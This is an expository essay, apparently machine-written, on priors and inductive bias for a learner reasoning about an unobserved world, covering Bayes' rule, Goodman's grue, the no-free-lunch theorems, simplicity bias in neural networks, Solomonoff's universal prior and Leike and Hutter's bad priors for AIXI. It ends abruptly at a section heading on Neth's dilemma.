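# Prior knowledge and inductive bias in an AI that reasons about a world it has never observed

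## What does it mean to reason about a world one has never observed?

Inductive inference is the step from what one has observed to what one has not, such as from past weather to tomorrow's or from a table of measurements to a law. In the eighteenth century David Hume asked what justifies this step, and philosophers still disagree about the answer. Statistics and machine learning mostly settle for a conditional answer, in which conclusions are justified given certain assumptions. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, calls this the establishment view among Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief. On this view, a rational person's beliefs must fit together and change correctly when evidence arrives, but rationality does not determine which beliefs to start from, and nobody can justify those in any absolute sense.

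People interpret new data using a lifetime of experience in the world, so they hardly notice how hard it is to reason without that experience. A computer program that receives a file of bits may have only what its designers built into it. How much it can infer about the world that produced the file depends on its prior knowledge and inductive bias, two terms that need exact definitions.

### Hypotheses, priors and evidence

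A hypothesis is a candidate explanation of some data, and it need not describe a mechanism. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, treat a complete hypothesis as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible string of observations, so they do not distinguish between a hypothesis, a model and an environment. "These bits are tosses of a fair coin" is a hypothesis in this sense because it assigns probability 1/2ⁿ to each string of n bits.

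The prior is the probability a learner gives each hypothesis before it sees the data. The likelihood is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true. The posterior is the probability of the hypothesis once the data are in, and Bayes' theorem connects the three:

posterior of H = (likelihood of H × prior of H) ÷ (the sum of likelihood × prior over all the hypotheses)

This example compares just two hypotheses about the string 01010101. Under the alternation hypothesis, 0 and 1 alternate forever, starting with 0, so the string is certain and its likelihood is 1. Under the coin hypothesis, each bit is the toss of a fair coin, so the likelihood is (1/2)^8, or 1/256.

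Anna believes the string came from an electronic device, where alternating signals are fairly common, so she puts the odds on alternation at 1 to 16. Boris believes somebody tossed a coin, but he allows a small chance of a prank and puts the odds at 1 to 4,096. Anna's posterior for alternation is (1 × 1/17) ÷ (1 × 1/17 + 1/256 × 16/17) = 16/17. The same calculation gives Boris 1/17.

| | Anna | Boris |
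|---|---|---|
| Prior for alternation | 1/17 (5.9%) | 1/4,097 (0.02%) |
| Likelihood under alternation | 1 | 1 |
| Likelihood under the coin | 1/256 | 1/256 |
| Posterior for alternation | 16/17 (94%) | 1/17 (6%) |
| Probability that the next bit is 0 | 97% | 53% |

Neither Anna nor Boris has made a mistake. Rathmanner and Hutter describe a similar case in which two men draw balls from the same urn, one getting 50 white and 20 black, the other 30 white and 40 black, and each properly arrives at his own estimate of the mixture. Those two saw different data, whereas Anna and Boris saw the same eight bits and differ only in their priors. Eight more alternating bits would bring Boris to 94% as well. This is what people mean when they say that enough data will wash out a prior, and it works here because the two hypotheses predict different things.

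The string multiplied both people's odds by 256, the ratio of the two likelihoods. Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the multiplication into addition, so the ratio of 256 becomes 8 bits of evidence. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* sets out this form, in which each observation with a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1 adds one bit. *How Much Evidence Does It Take?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) works through a lottery with 131,115,985 possible combinations. A box always beeps for the winning combination and beeps for a quarter of the losing ones, so each beep supplies 2 bits. If fourteen independent boxes all beep for a combination, the resulting 28 bits bring the odds to only about 2 to 1 in its favour. Reaching odds of roughly 128 to 1 takes 34 bits. Singling out one possibility takes more evidence when there are more to begin with, and a learner that knows nothing of its world faces far more possibilities than a lottery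 player does.

Yudkowsky warns that these bits are not the bits on a hard drive. A commenter pointed out that his post switches between measuring how improbable an outcome was and how strongly it favours one hypothesis over another. Soares (2016) distinguishes three units. A bit of data cuts the number of possible messages in half. A bit of information answers a yes-or-no question on which the observer was completely uncertain. A bit of evidence is an observation that supports one hypothesis twice as strongly as another. The distinction matters because a file can hold a billion bits of data but no evidence on the question a learner cares about.

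### Why the data never choose alone

A third hypothesis for the example is that the first eight bits alternate and every later bit is 1. This also makes 01010101 certain, so the string provides no evidence for choosing between it and plain alternation, even though the two predict different ninth bits. When several incompatible hypotheses fit all the data, the situation is called underdetermination. A ninth bit would eliminate one of the two, but anyone could then propose another hypothesis that differs from the remaining one at the tenth bit.

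Most people would pick plain alternation without deliberating, and whatever makes them do so is an inductive bias. The usual definition comes from Tom Mitchell in 1980. As *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) reports it, a bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation to another, apart from their consistency with the examples it has seen. Gordon and desJardins widen the term to any factor that influences which hypotheses a learner defines or selects, including consistency. Mitchell's narrower sense is more useful here because this section is concerned with the part of a conclusion that the data did not supply.

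A Bayesian learner's bias is explicit in its prior, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis. A neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers that training tunes to fit examples, has no such explicit list. Its bias comes from its architecture, as *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* explains, and also from the way engineers train it. That bias can be a preference rather than a prohibition. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) uses "soft inductive bias" for a preference among solutions that may fit the data equally well. For example, someone fitting a curve might allow only straight lines, or might allow curves of any order but add a penalty that grows with the order, so that a complicated curve is chosen only if it fits much better. In Bayesian terms, allowing only straight lines gives every other curve a prior of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise.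 The penalty instead gives complicated curves a small prior, which evidence can overcome.

The preference for short descriptions is the soft bias that theorists have studied most. The description length of some data is the number of bits in the shortest program found that reproduces them. In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald compares three strings of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001 throughout, so a one-line program can print it. The second records the tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program for it is much shorter than the string itself. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s in no particular order, and a good code can compress it to roughly 7,200 bits. Any regularity can be used to shorten the description, so a learner that searches for short descriptions is searching for regularities.

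The total description length is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis plus the number needed to state the data with the hypothesis's help. A richer hypothesis takes more bits to state but should reduce the number needed for the data. Grünwald's learner picks the hypothesis with the smallest total, and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) still states the principle in that form.

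The same paper gives the standard link between code lengths and probabilities, in which a description of L bits corresponds to a probability of 1/2ᴸ, so Anna and Boris can redo their calculations in bits. Boris needs about 12 bits to state the alternation hypothesis, and then no more to specify the string. He needs almost none to state the coin hypothesis, but 8 to specify the string. The coin hypothesis gives him the shorter total, so he favors it. Anna needs only about 4 bits to state the alternation hypothesis, so she favors alternation. A preference for short descriptions is therefore itself a prior, and it depends on the language used to write them. The most ambitious attempt to build a single all-purpose prior on this link is Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, which weights every computable hypothesis by the length of its programs, with shorter programs counting for more.

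### Three ways of never having observed a world

Rathmanner and Hutter remark that each day's beliefs depend on those of the day before, back to a first day. Learners that have "never observed" a world differ in their history before they begin to reason about it.

Some learners have only a record from unknown instruments. Examples are a program that receives a long string of bits with no label or manual, and a person who picks up a transmission from an alien civilisation, as in Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message*. The world produced the record, so the learner has observed it in a weak sense, but has no clue to how the bits came about. The learner also has no earlier experience of that world, so its prior is whatever its designers or construction happened to give it.

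A learner may also have trained in one world and then moved to another. Engineers often train a robot's controller in a simulator before they load it into a machine on a factory floor. What the controller learned in the simulator becomes its prior for the factory. That prior contains a great deal of information, but some of it may be false in the factory. If the simulated floor had no friction, the controller will make confident but wrong predictions about every step the robot takes.

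Another kind of learner has only other people's descriptions of the world. The obvious example is a language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text, when it is trained only on text and receives no images or sound. It has never taken a measurement, but people have already taken measurements, named the quantities, chosen the units and written down the laws, so the model has "temperature" and "metre" available from the start. It also picks up the writers' omissions and mistakes, and many details about who they were and where they lived.

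### Three layers of assumption

To infer a world from bits, a learner has to assume something about the encoding, the laws, and the arrangement of the environment. It can be right about one of these and wrong about the others.

The encoding is the rule that turned measurements into bits. The sixteen bits 0000000100000000 stand for 256 if they are read as one number with the larger places first. Many computers store the two halves of such a number in the opposite order, in which case the same bits stand for 1. They could also be two separate eight-bit numbers, 1 and 0. The data often help identify the right reading, because a wrong one tends to turn a smooth series of measurements into a jagged one, which takes more bits to describe.

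Laws are the regularities that hold whatever the circumstances. Grünwald gives the example of a table listing the heights from which someone dropped an object and the times it took to land. One can make the table much shorter by stating Newton's law as a quadratic formula, then the heights, then the small deviations of the measured times from the formula. A learner that finds the formula still has to assume that it holds for heights outside the table and will still hold tomorrow. This assumption fails under the third hypothesis about the eight bits.

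The arrangement of the environment is what happens to be where, and what acts on what. Suppose a thermometer's reading rises every morning and falls every evening. It may hang in a garden, where the sun warms it, or in an office, where a timer switches on the heating at seven. The laws of heat are the same in both places, but the two arrangements lead to different expectations about what will happen on a cloudy day or after someone unplugs the timer. A month of readings may not be enough to tell which arrangement is producing them.

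### Structure and meaning

Suppose a learner receives the thermometer's file with no heading and no unit. The file holds 43,200 numbers between 281 and 299, which rise and fall smoothly in a pattern that roughly repeats every 1,440 entries. A competent learner will find this pattern and write a short program that produces a wave of the right length and height, plus a list of corrections. It can then forecast the next reading rather well. Everything it has learned is structure, meaning the pattern in the data.

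The pattern's meaning is what it stands for in the world. The numbers here are air temperatures in kelvin, recorded once a minute for thirty days. But they could equally be the water level in centimetres of a reservoir that a town draws down by day and a pump refills at night. If both accounts use the same wave and the same corrections, they give every number in the file the same probability, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the file is not evidence for one account over the other. Searching for shorter programs does not help, because a program can print the numbers without mentioning temperature or reservoirs. The file also does not show that 1,440 entries make up a day rather than one turn of some slow machine.

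A learner can sometimes work out what its numbers measure. If it already knows how air and reservoirs behave, it does not expect the same wave from both. It might know that clear nights cool the air fastest just after sunset, or that a pump starts and stops abruptly, and it can then use the exact shape of the curve as evidence. A second column of humidity readings would help this learner further, but to a learner without that background it would only be more structure. A learner that could intervene, setting some variable instead of only watching it, might hold a flame to the sensor and see which numbers jump. A learner with only a fixed record and no background knowledge can neither interpret the curve this way nor intervene.

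Background knowledge of this kind usually carries traces of where it came from. In the formula behind Grünwald's table, the distance an object falls in metres is about 4.9 times the square of the time in seconds. Distance would increase with the square of the time near the surface of any planet, as long as air resistance is negligible, but the 4.9 comes from the strength of Earth's gravity. So what looks like a general law contains an origin fact, which is a particular fact about where, when or by whom a learner or its knowledge was produced.

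Two questions follow. One is which priors about encodings, laws and arrangements let a learner make inferences about an unobserved world, and how much each lets it infer. The other is whether a learner can have general knowledge of how worlds work without also having the origin facts that came with it.

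## Can a learner do without prior assumptions?

The sun has risen every morning so far, so everyone expects it to rise tomorrow. Hume asked what justifies this inference. Logic does not, because there is no contradiction in the sun failing to rise tomorrow. Nor can we argue that the future will resemble the past because it always has, since that argument already assumes that past patterns will continue. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, start from this circularity and remark that people reason inductively anyway whenever they learn from experience.

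### Green emeralds and grue ones

Even a proof that past patterns continue, which would solve Hume's problem, would not settle what to predict, because the same past contains many patterns. The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed this out in 1954 with an invented word, "grue". An object is grue if somebody examines it before a certain date, here 1 January 2050, and it is green, or if nobody examines it before that date and it is blue.

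Every emerald examined so far is green. Each is also grue, which means that it is either first examined before 2050 and green, or not examined before then and blue. The same stones therefore support both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", although an emerald first examined in 2050 would be green under the first hypothesis and blue under the second. No stone has to change colour, because the grue hypothesis sorts emeralds by when someone first examines them. Both hypotheses give the colours observed so far a probability of 1, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and a million more green emeralds before 2050 would not favour either hypothesis. The hypothesis that a string alternates for eight bits and then turns to 1s works the same way, with a position in the string in place of the date.

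A natural objection is that "grue" is contrived because its definition includes a date. Goodman replied with a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before 2050 and green otherwise. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2050, otherwise bleen", so to that person "green" is the word with the date in it. Preferring the simpler hypothesis does not obviously help, because which hypothesis is shorter depends on the language. The same problem arises with the choice of reference machine.

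Goodman himself appealed to habit, arguing that people are justified in projecting "green" into the future because they have a long record of doing so successfully. That may satisfy a speaker of English, but a program that has just received its first file has no such record.

### Eight kinds of oatmeal

Machine learning has its own version of the argument, which one can check by counting. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, use the example of bowls of oatmeal that are hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. These three binary features make 2³ = 8 kinds of bowl. If the features determine whether a bowl is tasty (T) or not (N), there are 2⁸ = 256 possible functions from kinds to labels. Suppose a learner has tasted every kind except the two that are both hot and bright, and found none of them tasty. Only four of the 256 functions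 fit those six labels, and they differ only on the two untasted kinds.

Mitchell (1980), in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, argued that an unbiased learner can get no further than this. Such a learner starts with all 256 functions as candidates and rejects one only when the data contradict it. Two of the four remaining functions make a hot, bright bowl with no smell tasty and two do not, so the learner cannot predict its taste. If it tastes that bowl, two functions remain, and they disagree about the last untasted kind. The learner can report only what it has tasted. To go further, it must prefer some of the remaining functions to others, and the data cannot supply that preference because all the remaining functions fit the data.

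That leaves open whether one preference is any better than another. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compared learners that do have preferences, and his result became known as the no-free-lunch theorem. In the oatmeal case it comes down to this table, where each column shows how often a learner is right about the two untasted kinds:

| True labels of the two untasted kinds | Learner guesses N, N | Learner guesses N, T | Learner guesses T, T |
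|---|---|---|---|
| N, N | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| N, T | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| T, N | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| T, T | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A learner that guesses T, N also averages 50%. The count is the same whatever labels the six tasted kinds have, so every learner, however clever, averages 50% over all 256 functions. For instance, cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learning methods, tests each method on held-back data and keeps the one that does best, while anti-cross-validation keeps the one that does worst. Wolpert showed that each procedure beats the other on equally many target functions.

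Wolpert scored learners only on cases outside the training data, and he counted each answer as simply right or wrong. He found that some learners do better than others under different penalties, such as squared error. If the labels are 0 and 1, always guessing 1/2 gives a squared error of 1/4 per case, whereas guessing 0 or 1 gives 1/2 on average. But this only rewards caution, and the cautious learner has still learned nothing about the hot, bright bowls.

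### The uniform average

The last row of the table depends on giving the four functions equal weight. The theorem relies mainly on this premise, a uniform average over functions, which is much stronger than it looks. Goldblum and colleagues apply it to someone who has seen a million 1s in a row and must guess the next bit. If every labelling is equally likely, the next bit is still as likely to be 0 as 1.

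Weighting all strings equally is equivalent to assuming the coin hypothesis. Boris believed in the coin too, but he gave alternation a small chance, so enough alternating bits could change his mind. A learner that weights all strings equally in the hope of assuming nothing has given the coin hypothesis a prior of 1. It is certain that the world has no pattern, and no string could change its mind. Early critics of the theorem made the same objection. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, Rao and colleagues argued in 1995 that a uniform distribution over functions defines a random universe in which nobody can learn anything. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz added that such a prior gives probability 1 to sequences that no program can compute.

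Wolpert argued in defence that one can replace the uniform average with another prior over functions, but as many priors favour algorithm A as favour algorithm B, so anyone who uses A needs a reason to think the true prior favours A. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this argument applies the uniform average to priors instead of functions, where it needs just as much justification. They also doubt that learning problems are drawn from any objective distribution. I find their answer persuasive against the claim that all algorithms are equivalent.

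It does not show that a learner can do without assumptions, because a weaker theorem holds without any averaging. For every rule that maps data to conclusions, there is some situation in which it does badly while another rule does well. Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 how to build such a situation for any computable predictor of bits, and Sterkenburg gives a short form of the argument. At every step, the next bit is the one to which the predictor gives the lower probability, or one chosen by a fixed rule if both have a probability of 1/2. The predictor therefore never gives the true bit a probability above 1/2, yet a short program that contains a copy of the predictor generates the whole sequence, so a different predictor could get every bit right.

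### Justification relative to a model

Textbooks contain proofs that some learning methods are good, even though every rule fails somewhere. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain this by distinguishing two kinds of method. A data-only method takes in data and returns a conclusion, so its bias is built in and needs defending. A model-dependent method also takes in a model, an explicit set of hypotheses chosen by the person who applies the method. We can then ask whether the method does as well as possible relative to whatever model it receives. Choosing the hypothesis in the model with the fewest errors on the training data passes this test under suitable conditions, while choosing the one with the most errors does not. Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend cross-validation over anti-cross-validation in the same way.

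Suppose the model in the oatmeal example is that taste depends on at most one of the three features. Only eight of the 256 functions satisfy it. Two ignore every feature, and each feature has two that depend on it alone. After six bad bowls, the only one of the eight that still fits is the function on which no oatmeal is tasty, so the learner can predict N for both untasted kinds. If the model is right, so is the prediction. But if oatmeal is tasty exactly when it is both hot and bright, the learner will be wrong about both kinds, and it could not have discovered this from the six bowls.

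*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) likewise allows a justification relative to a model but no absolute justification for any model. Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not regard this as a defeat. In their view, a scientist needs only reasons for using a particular model in a particular application, not the general guarantee that the world is suited to induction, which Hume and Wolpert both assumed was necessary. The scientist's reasons usually come from prior knowledge of the subject. A learner that has only a file of bits from an unknown world has no such knowledge, so this local answer leaves most of the learner's problem unsolved.

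### Real data are compressible

Goldblum and colleagues challenge the premise by testing whether real data look like draws from a uniform distribution. A uniform draw, like a run of coin tosses, almost never compresses well. They compressed a collection of Amazon reviews to 393.2 megabytes, including the program needed to unpack it. After they shuffled the data at random, the figure rose to 836.7 megabytes. For a collection of recorded speech, the figures were 8.36 and 9.69 gigabytes. The probability of compressing uniformly random data as far as the reviews is below 1 in 10 to the power of 1.29 billion.

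They also tested whether a network's bias could suit data its designers never had in mind. Convolutional networks are built for images, and their architecture favours patterns among neighbouring pixels. The researchers took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each feature into a pixel, and trained a small convolutional network on the resulting images, where neighbouring pixels were unrelated. The network still predicted well on new cases. A mathematical bound on its error, based only on how far the trained network can be compressed, came close to the actual error, which suggests that a general preference for simple functions accounted for most of its success.

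Whether networks have this preference before they see any data is a separate question, and an important one for a learner with no experience. Goldblum and colleagues generated 100,000 sequences of 100 bits from each of several versions of GPT-2, an early language model, and compared their average complexity with that of uniformly random sequences:

| Source of the sequences | Average complexity |
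|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 98.36 |
| GPT-2 Base, untrained | 98.00 |
| GPT-2 Large, untrained | 98.00 |
| GPT-2 Base, trained | 60.81 |
| GPT-2 Large, trained | 46.34 |

The untrained networks differ from chance by only about a third of a point, though with so many samples the difference is almost certainly real. After training on text, the difference is 38 to 52 points. On this measure, nearly all of the preference for simple sequences came from experience of one particular world.

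### Measuring the prior of an untrained network

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, found a much larger bias in a setting small enough to examine closely. Their networks learned functions that take seven bits and return one. Seven bits make 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, such functions. They randomly set the adjustable numbers in a network with ten layers of 40 units 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. A function's frequency estimates its prior, the probability that the network computes it before training. To measure a function's complexity, they wrote its 128 outputs as a string and applied a standard compression measure.

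A function's prior probability fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ, where K is its complexity. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so the two trends cancel, and the network is about as likely to start with a simple function as with a complex one. A weaker bias would not offset the growth in the number of functions. If the prior fell only as 2 to the power of −K/2, functions of complexity 100 would together be about a trillion times as probable as functions of complexity 20.

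The researchers could test this because widening the spread of the random settings weakens the bias in networks of this type. With a spread of 8 instead of 1, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but complex functions outnumbered them by so much that the network mostly produced complex ones. The researchers trained both versions to make no errors on 64 of the 128 inputs, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picked one of these uniformly at random did no better than chance, as Wolpert's count implies. The network with the stronger bias made far fewer errors than the other when the target function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

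Multiplying the measured prior by the likelihood also predicted well how complex the trained networks' functions would be. This is good evidence that the bias was already in the prior and that training mostly preserved it. Larger networks showed a similar pattern on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and 5,000 small photographs, with errors rising as the spread widened, but the researchers could not calculate the likelihoods in those cases. They expect other biases, some from the training procedure, to matter a good deal in systems such as GPT-4.

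It is unclear how to reconcile this strong bias with the tiny one in untrained GPT-2. Part of the difference probably comes from how the bias was measured. Goldblum and colleagues' networks produced their sequences by random sampling, which adds noise at every bit, whereas Mingard and colleagues recorded the definite answer that a network gave to each input. Neither figure can safely be taken as the simplicity bias of neural networks in general.

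### Which assumptions?

None of these measurements overturns the count. Mingard and colleagues accept that, averaged over all target functions, their biased networks do as badly as the unbiased learner. The networks succeed because the targets people care about are not a uniform sample, and the evidence for that comes from data sets people have already collected. Goldblum and colleagues concede that nobody can prove mathematically that other data sets will be similar. Expecting the next data set to be similar repeats Hume's step from observed to unobserved cases, and expecting the same of a world nobody has sampled takes that step further.

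Even in this world, simplicity can mislead. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a simple solution to a hard problem is often a shortcut, a superficial feature that works on the training data and fails elsewhere, and proposes a prior against such solutions. A preference for simple functions also does not guarantee a preference for the true laws. Researchers have since tested this with an inductive bias probe on networks trained on motion.

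The conditional view still stands, although Sterkenburg mentions that de Canson disputed both its history and its success in 2025. A learner needs assumptions, and it can justify its conclusions relative to them. Which assumptions it should make about an unknown world is an open question, and the usual first proposal is to favour short descriptions.

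## Does a preference for simple explanations settle which prior to use?

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff turned the preference for short descriptions into a complete prior. It covers every pattern that a computer program could produce, and a learner can start from it without knowing anything about the subject. Rathmanner and Hutter argue that it solves the problem of induction in much the same sense that classical logic solves the problem of deduction. Whether they are right depends largely on what "short" means, which in turn depends on the computer that runs the programs.

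### From programs to probabilities

The universal prior starts from a reference machine, a computer that can imitate any other computer given the right instructions. The machine reads one string of bits as its program and writes another string, which it cannot later change. Each program represents the hypothesis that the world produces the bits the program prints.

Suppose someone writes the program by tossing a coin for each bit. A particular 3-bit program has a probability of 1/8, and a particular 20-bit program has a probability of about one in a million. A program of L bits gets the weight 2⁻ᴸ. Rathmanner and Hutter reach the same weights by treating all long programs of equal length as equally likely. Of the 1,024 strings of ten bits, 128 begin with any given 3-bit program. If the machine ignores whatever follows those three bits, all 128 strings produce the same output, so the 3-bit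 program again gets a weight of 128/1,024, or 1/8.

Wolpert's average also weighted strings equally, but those strings were the possible outputs, and a learner that started with those weights could learn nothing. Weighting a computer's inputs equally instead favors orderly outputs, because a great many inputs lead to the same orderly output.

The probability of some data x is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x:

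M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

The sum leaves out padded programs, which would still print x without their last bits. The remaining programs may print anything after x, and the learner bases its predictions on what they print next. The probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1) ÷ M(x), where x1 is x followed by a 1. After a run of zeros, a 20-bit program that prints zeros forever has 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, times the weight of a 35-bit program that prints the same zeros and then turns to ones. If these were the only two programs, the learner would be almost certain of another zero.

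The length of the shortest program for something is its Kolmogorov complexity, K. We can build the same prior, up to a constant factor, by giving each hypothesis the weight 2⁻ᴷ and allowing hypotheses that are themselves random, such as biased coins. No computable hypothesis gets a weight of zero, so enough evidence can raise the weight of any of them.

### The bound on total error

Suppose the true source is a program of K bits that prints an endless string. At every step the learner gives some probability to the wrong bit. Over all time, these probabilities add up to at most K × ln 2, or about 0.69 × K.

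The true program adds 2⁻ᴷ to M(x) however long the data get, so the learner's probability for the true string never falls below 2⁻ᴷ. That probability is the product of the probabilities p that the learner gave to each true bit in turn. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the values of −ln p add up to at most K × ln 2. The learner gave each wrong bit a probability of at most 1 − p, which is never more than −ln p, so the probabilities of the wrong bits also add up to at most K × ln 2.

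If the source takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total is at most 693. The learner can therefore give the wrong bit a probability of one half or more at most 1,386 times, even if the string never ends. Solomonoff proved a similar result for random sources: the expected squared differences between the learner's probabilities and the true ones have a finite sum, which also grows with K. Neither result requires the learner to know anything about its source beforehand.

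The guarantee limits the total error but not when the errors occur. A source can behave simply for a billion steps and then change, and the errors that follow still fit within the bound because a source that changes in a complicated way has a large K. Rathmanner and Hutter give a second bound, for the errors still to come, which depends mainly on how many bits it takes to describe the source given the data so far. In their example, a complicated image of about a million bits repeats forever. The bound on total error is in the hundreds of thousands, but very few errors can remain after one full copy of the image. If the future is nothing like the past, however, the second bound is almost as large as the first. Hume's assumption that the future resembles the past thus appears in the formula as a term whose size the learner cannot know.

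The result also requires a source that some program can compute, and a learner that no program can compute. This is how the universal prior escapes Putnam's argument, which defeats every computable predictor. Sterkenburg explains that a computer can produce a series of estimates that eventually settle on the learner's prediction, but nobody can tell at any stage how close they have come. (Even a rough estimate means searching through a vast number of programs.)

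### What changes with the machine

Program length is always length on some particular machine. The standard defence of the universal prior is the invariance theorem. For any two universal machines A and B there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

K on A ≤ K on B + c

The constant c is the length of an interpreter, a program that lets A run programs written for B, so it does not depend on x. The prior based on A therefore gives every string at least 2⁻ᶜ times the probability that the prior based on B gives it. An interpreter that lets B run programs written for A gives a similar bound in the other direction.

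The two priors agree up to a constant factor, but that constant can be very large. If the interpreters take 1,000 bits each, the priors can differ over a string by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 1 followed by 301 zeros. A thousand bits is only 125 characters of plain text, but a machine's designer could use them to store a 400-bit message and an arbitrary 400-bit continuation, and let a program of a few bits print both. Anyone who received that message and used that machine would confidently predict the designer's continuation. Rathmanner and Hutter accept this, and say that for any short string and any finite continuation, there is a machine that predicts that continuation from the string.

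Sterkenburg shows that for two machines fixed in advance, the difference in complexity per bit approaches zero as more data is collected. But someone who already has the data can choose machines that make the difference in complexity arbitrarily large. A learner with a single file from an unknown world is in this second situation, since it has the data before it chooses a machine.

### A machine on which switching is simple

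Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, calls a machine "gruesome", after Goodman's "grue", if a string of zeros that turns into ones is simpler on it than a string of zeros alone. Such a machine is easy to build from an ordinary universal machine by leaving the first 500,000 bits of its output alone and flipping every bit after that. The new machine is still universal because a program can flip the later bits in advance, so that the second flip restores them.

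Suppose it takes 20 bits to program the ordinary machine to print zeros forever, and another 40 bits to add "and flip everything after bit 500,000". For a string of a million bits, the comparison is as follows:

| | Ordinary machine | Gruesome machine |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest program for a million zeros | 20 bits | 60 bits |
| Shortest program for zeros that turn to ones halfway | 60 bits | 20 bits |
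| Prior odds on the constant string | a trillion to 1 for | a trillion to 1 against |
| The same odds after 500,000 zeros | a trillion to 1 for | a trillion to 1 against |
| Prediction for the next bit | 0 | 1 |

Half a million bits have not moved either learner's odds, because both hypotheses predicted every one of them. If the next bit is a 0, the learner with the gruesome machine will drop the switching hypothesis and expect zeros from then on. It will have made one bad error, where its bound allowed about 42 and the other learner's allowed 14, so the theorem holds for both machines. But if the file ends at bit 500,000, the choice of machine determines the answer.

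Attaching the flipping device to the gruesome machine turns it back into the ordinary one, because flipping a bit twice restores it. Calling the device artificial is therefore no reason to prefer the ordinary machine. Goodman made the same argument with "bleen".

### Why a bad prior is worse for an agent

A predictor with a bad machine makes more errors for a while. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that an agent, which also has to choose actions, can do badly for as long as it runs. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter designed. It weights every computable environment using a universal prior and takes the actions with the highest expected future reward, counting near rewards more than distant ones.

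Leike and Hutter's main construction is the dogmatic prior. It starts with any computable policy, such as doing nothing, and an environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary universal prior would predict while the agent follows that policy. If the agent ever departs from the policy, the reward is zero forever, an outcome they call hell. The dogmatic prior gives this environment a very large weight and every other computable environment a small but nonzero weight, as the definition of a universal prior requires.

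If rewards range from 0 to 1 and the one adjustable number in the construction is set to 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that disobedience leads to hell. As long as it obeys, the threatening environment and the ordinary prior predict the same observations, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the agent stays 99% sure. Any disobedient action has an expected value below 0.01. So if the agent expects an average reward of 0.02 from doing nothing, it will do nothing, even if a different action would bring a reward of 1 at every step from then on.

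A machine with this prior need not look very strange. Leike and Hutter calculate that running the ordinary machine's programs on it takes at most 7 extra bits in this case. For agents with a fixed lifespan, they also construct a machine that scrambles the effect of the agent's actions with random bits, so every policy looks equally good.

A predictor sees the true next bit whether or not it guessed correctly, so a false hypothesis loses weight whenever it predicts worse than the true one. An agent, however, sees only the results of the actions it takes. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly, but a false belief about an action it never takes can last forever. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns 1 for every bit it predicts correctly and has a dogmatic prior in favour of a policy that gets every third bit right. The agent sticks to that policy and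 does worse than random guessing. An agent that maximises only its next reward does not get stuck this way, because no later punishment can deter it.

Exploration is a partial remedy. An agent called BayesExp adds bursts of exploration, and its average performance approaches the best available from its current situation, whichever machine its prior uses. But it must sometimes take actions that it believes are very likely to be harmful or dangerous. It can also meet this standard after falling into a trap, as long as it then behaves optimally inside it. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proved related guarantees for Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its posterior and acts for a while as if it were true. The stronger of these guarantees, a limit on how fast the agent's losses grow, applies only if the environment lets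 the agent recover from its mistakes, and a learner that has never observed the world has no grounds for assuming that it does.

### The search for a natural machine

Ideally, a definition of a natural machine would exclude gruesome and dogmatic machines. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest that a natural machine is one without extreme biases, and they offer the assembly language of an ordinary processor as a fairly neutral choice. Building a long string into a new programming language does not make the string simpler by this standard, because the program's translation into assembly includes the string in full.

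They admit that nobody has a rigorous definition of "natural". Under the best candidate, a machine is natural if a short program on some agreed machine can interpret it. This excludes machines with long strings built in, but not the gruesome machine above, whose interpreter needs only the 40 bits that describe the flipping device. Those 40 bits were enough to reverse the odds. The test also needs an agreed machine to start from. Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that choosing the most natural one is circular, and add that the problem seems philosophically unsolvable but matters little in practice.

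Markus Müller tried in 2010 to avoid the circularity by scoring machines according to how easily other machines can simulate them. He imagined a process that moves at random from machine to machine, with a move more likely when the first machine needs only a short interpreter to simulate the second. If the process had a stable long-run distribution over machines, that distribution would provide the scores without anyone having to choose a starting point. Leike and Hutter call the attempt remarkable but unsuccessful, because Müller found that no stable distribution exists.

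### Neth's dilemma

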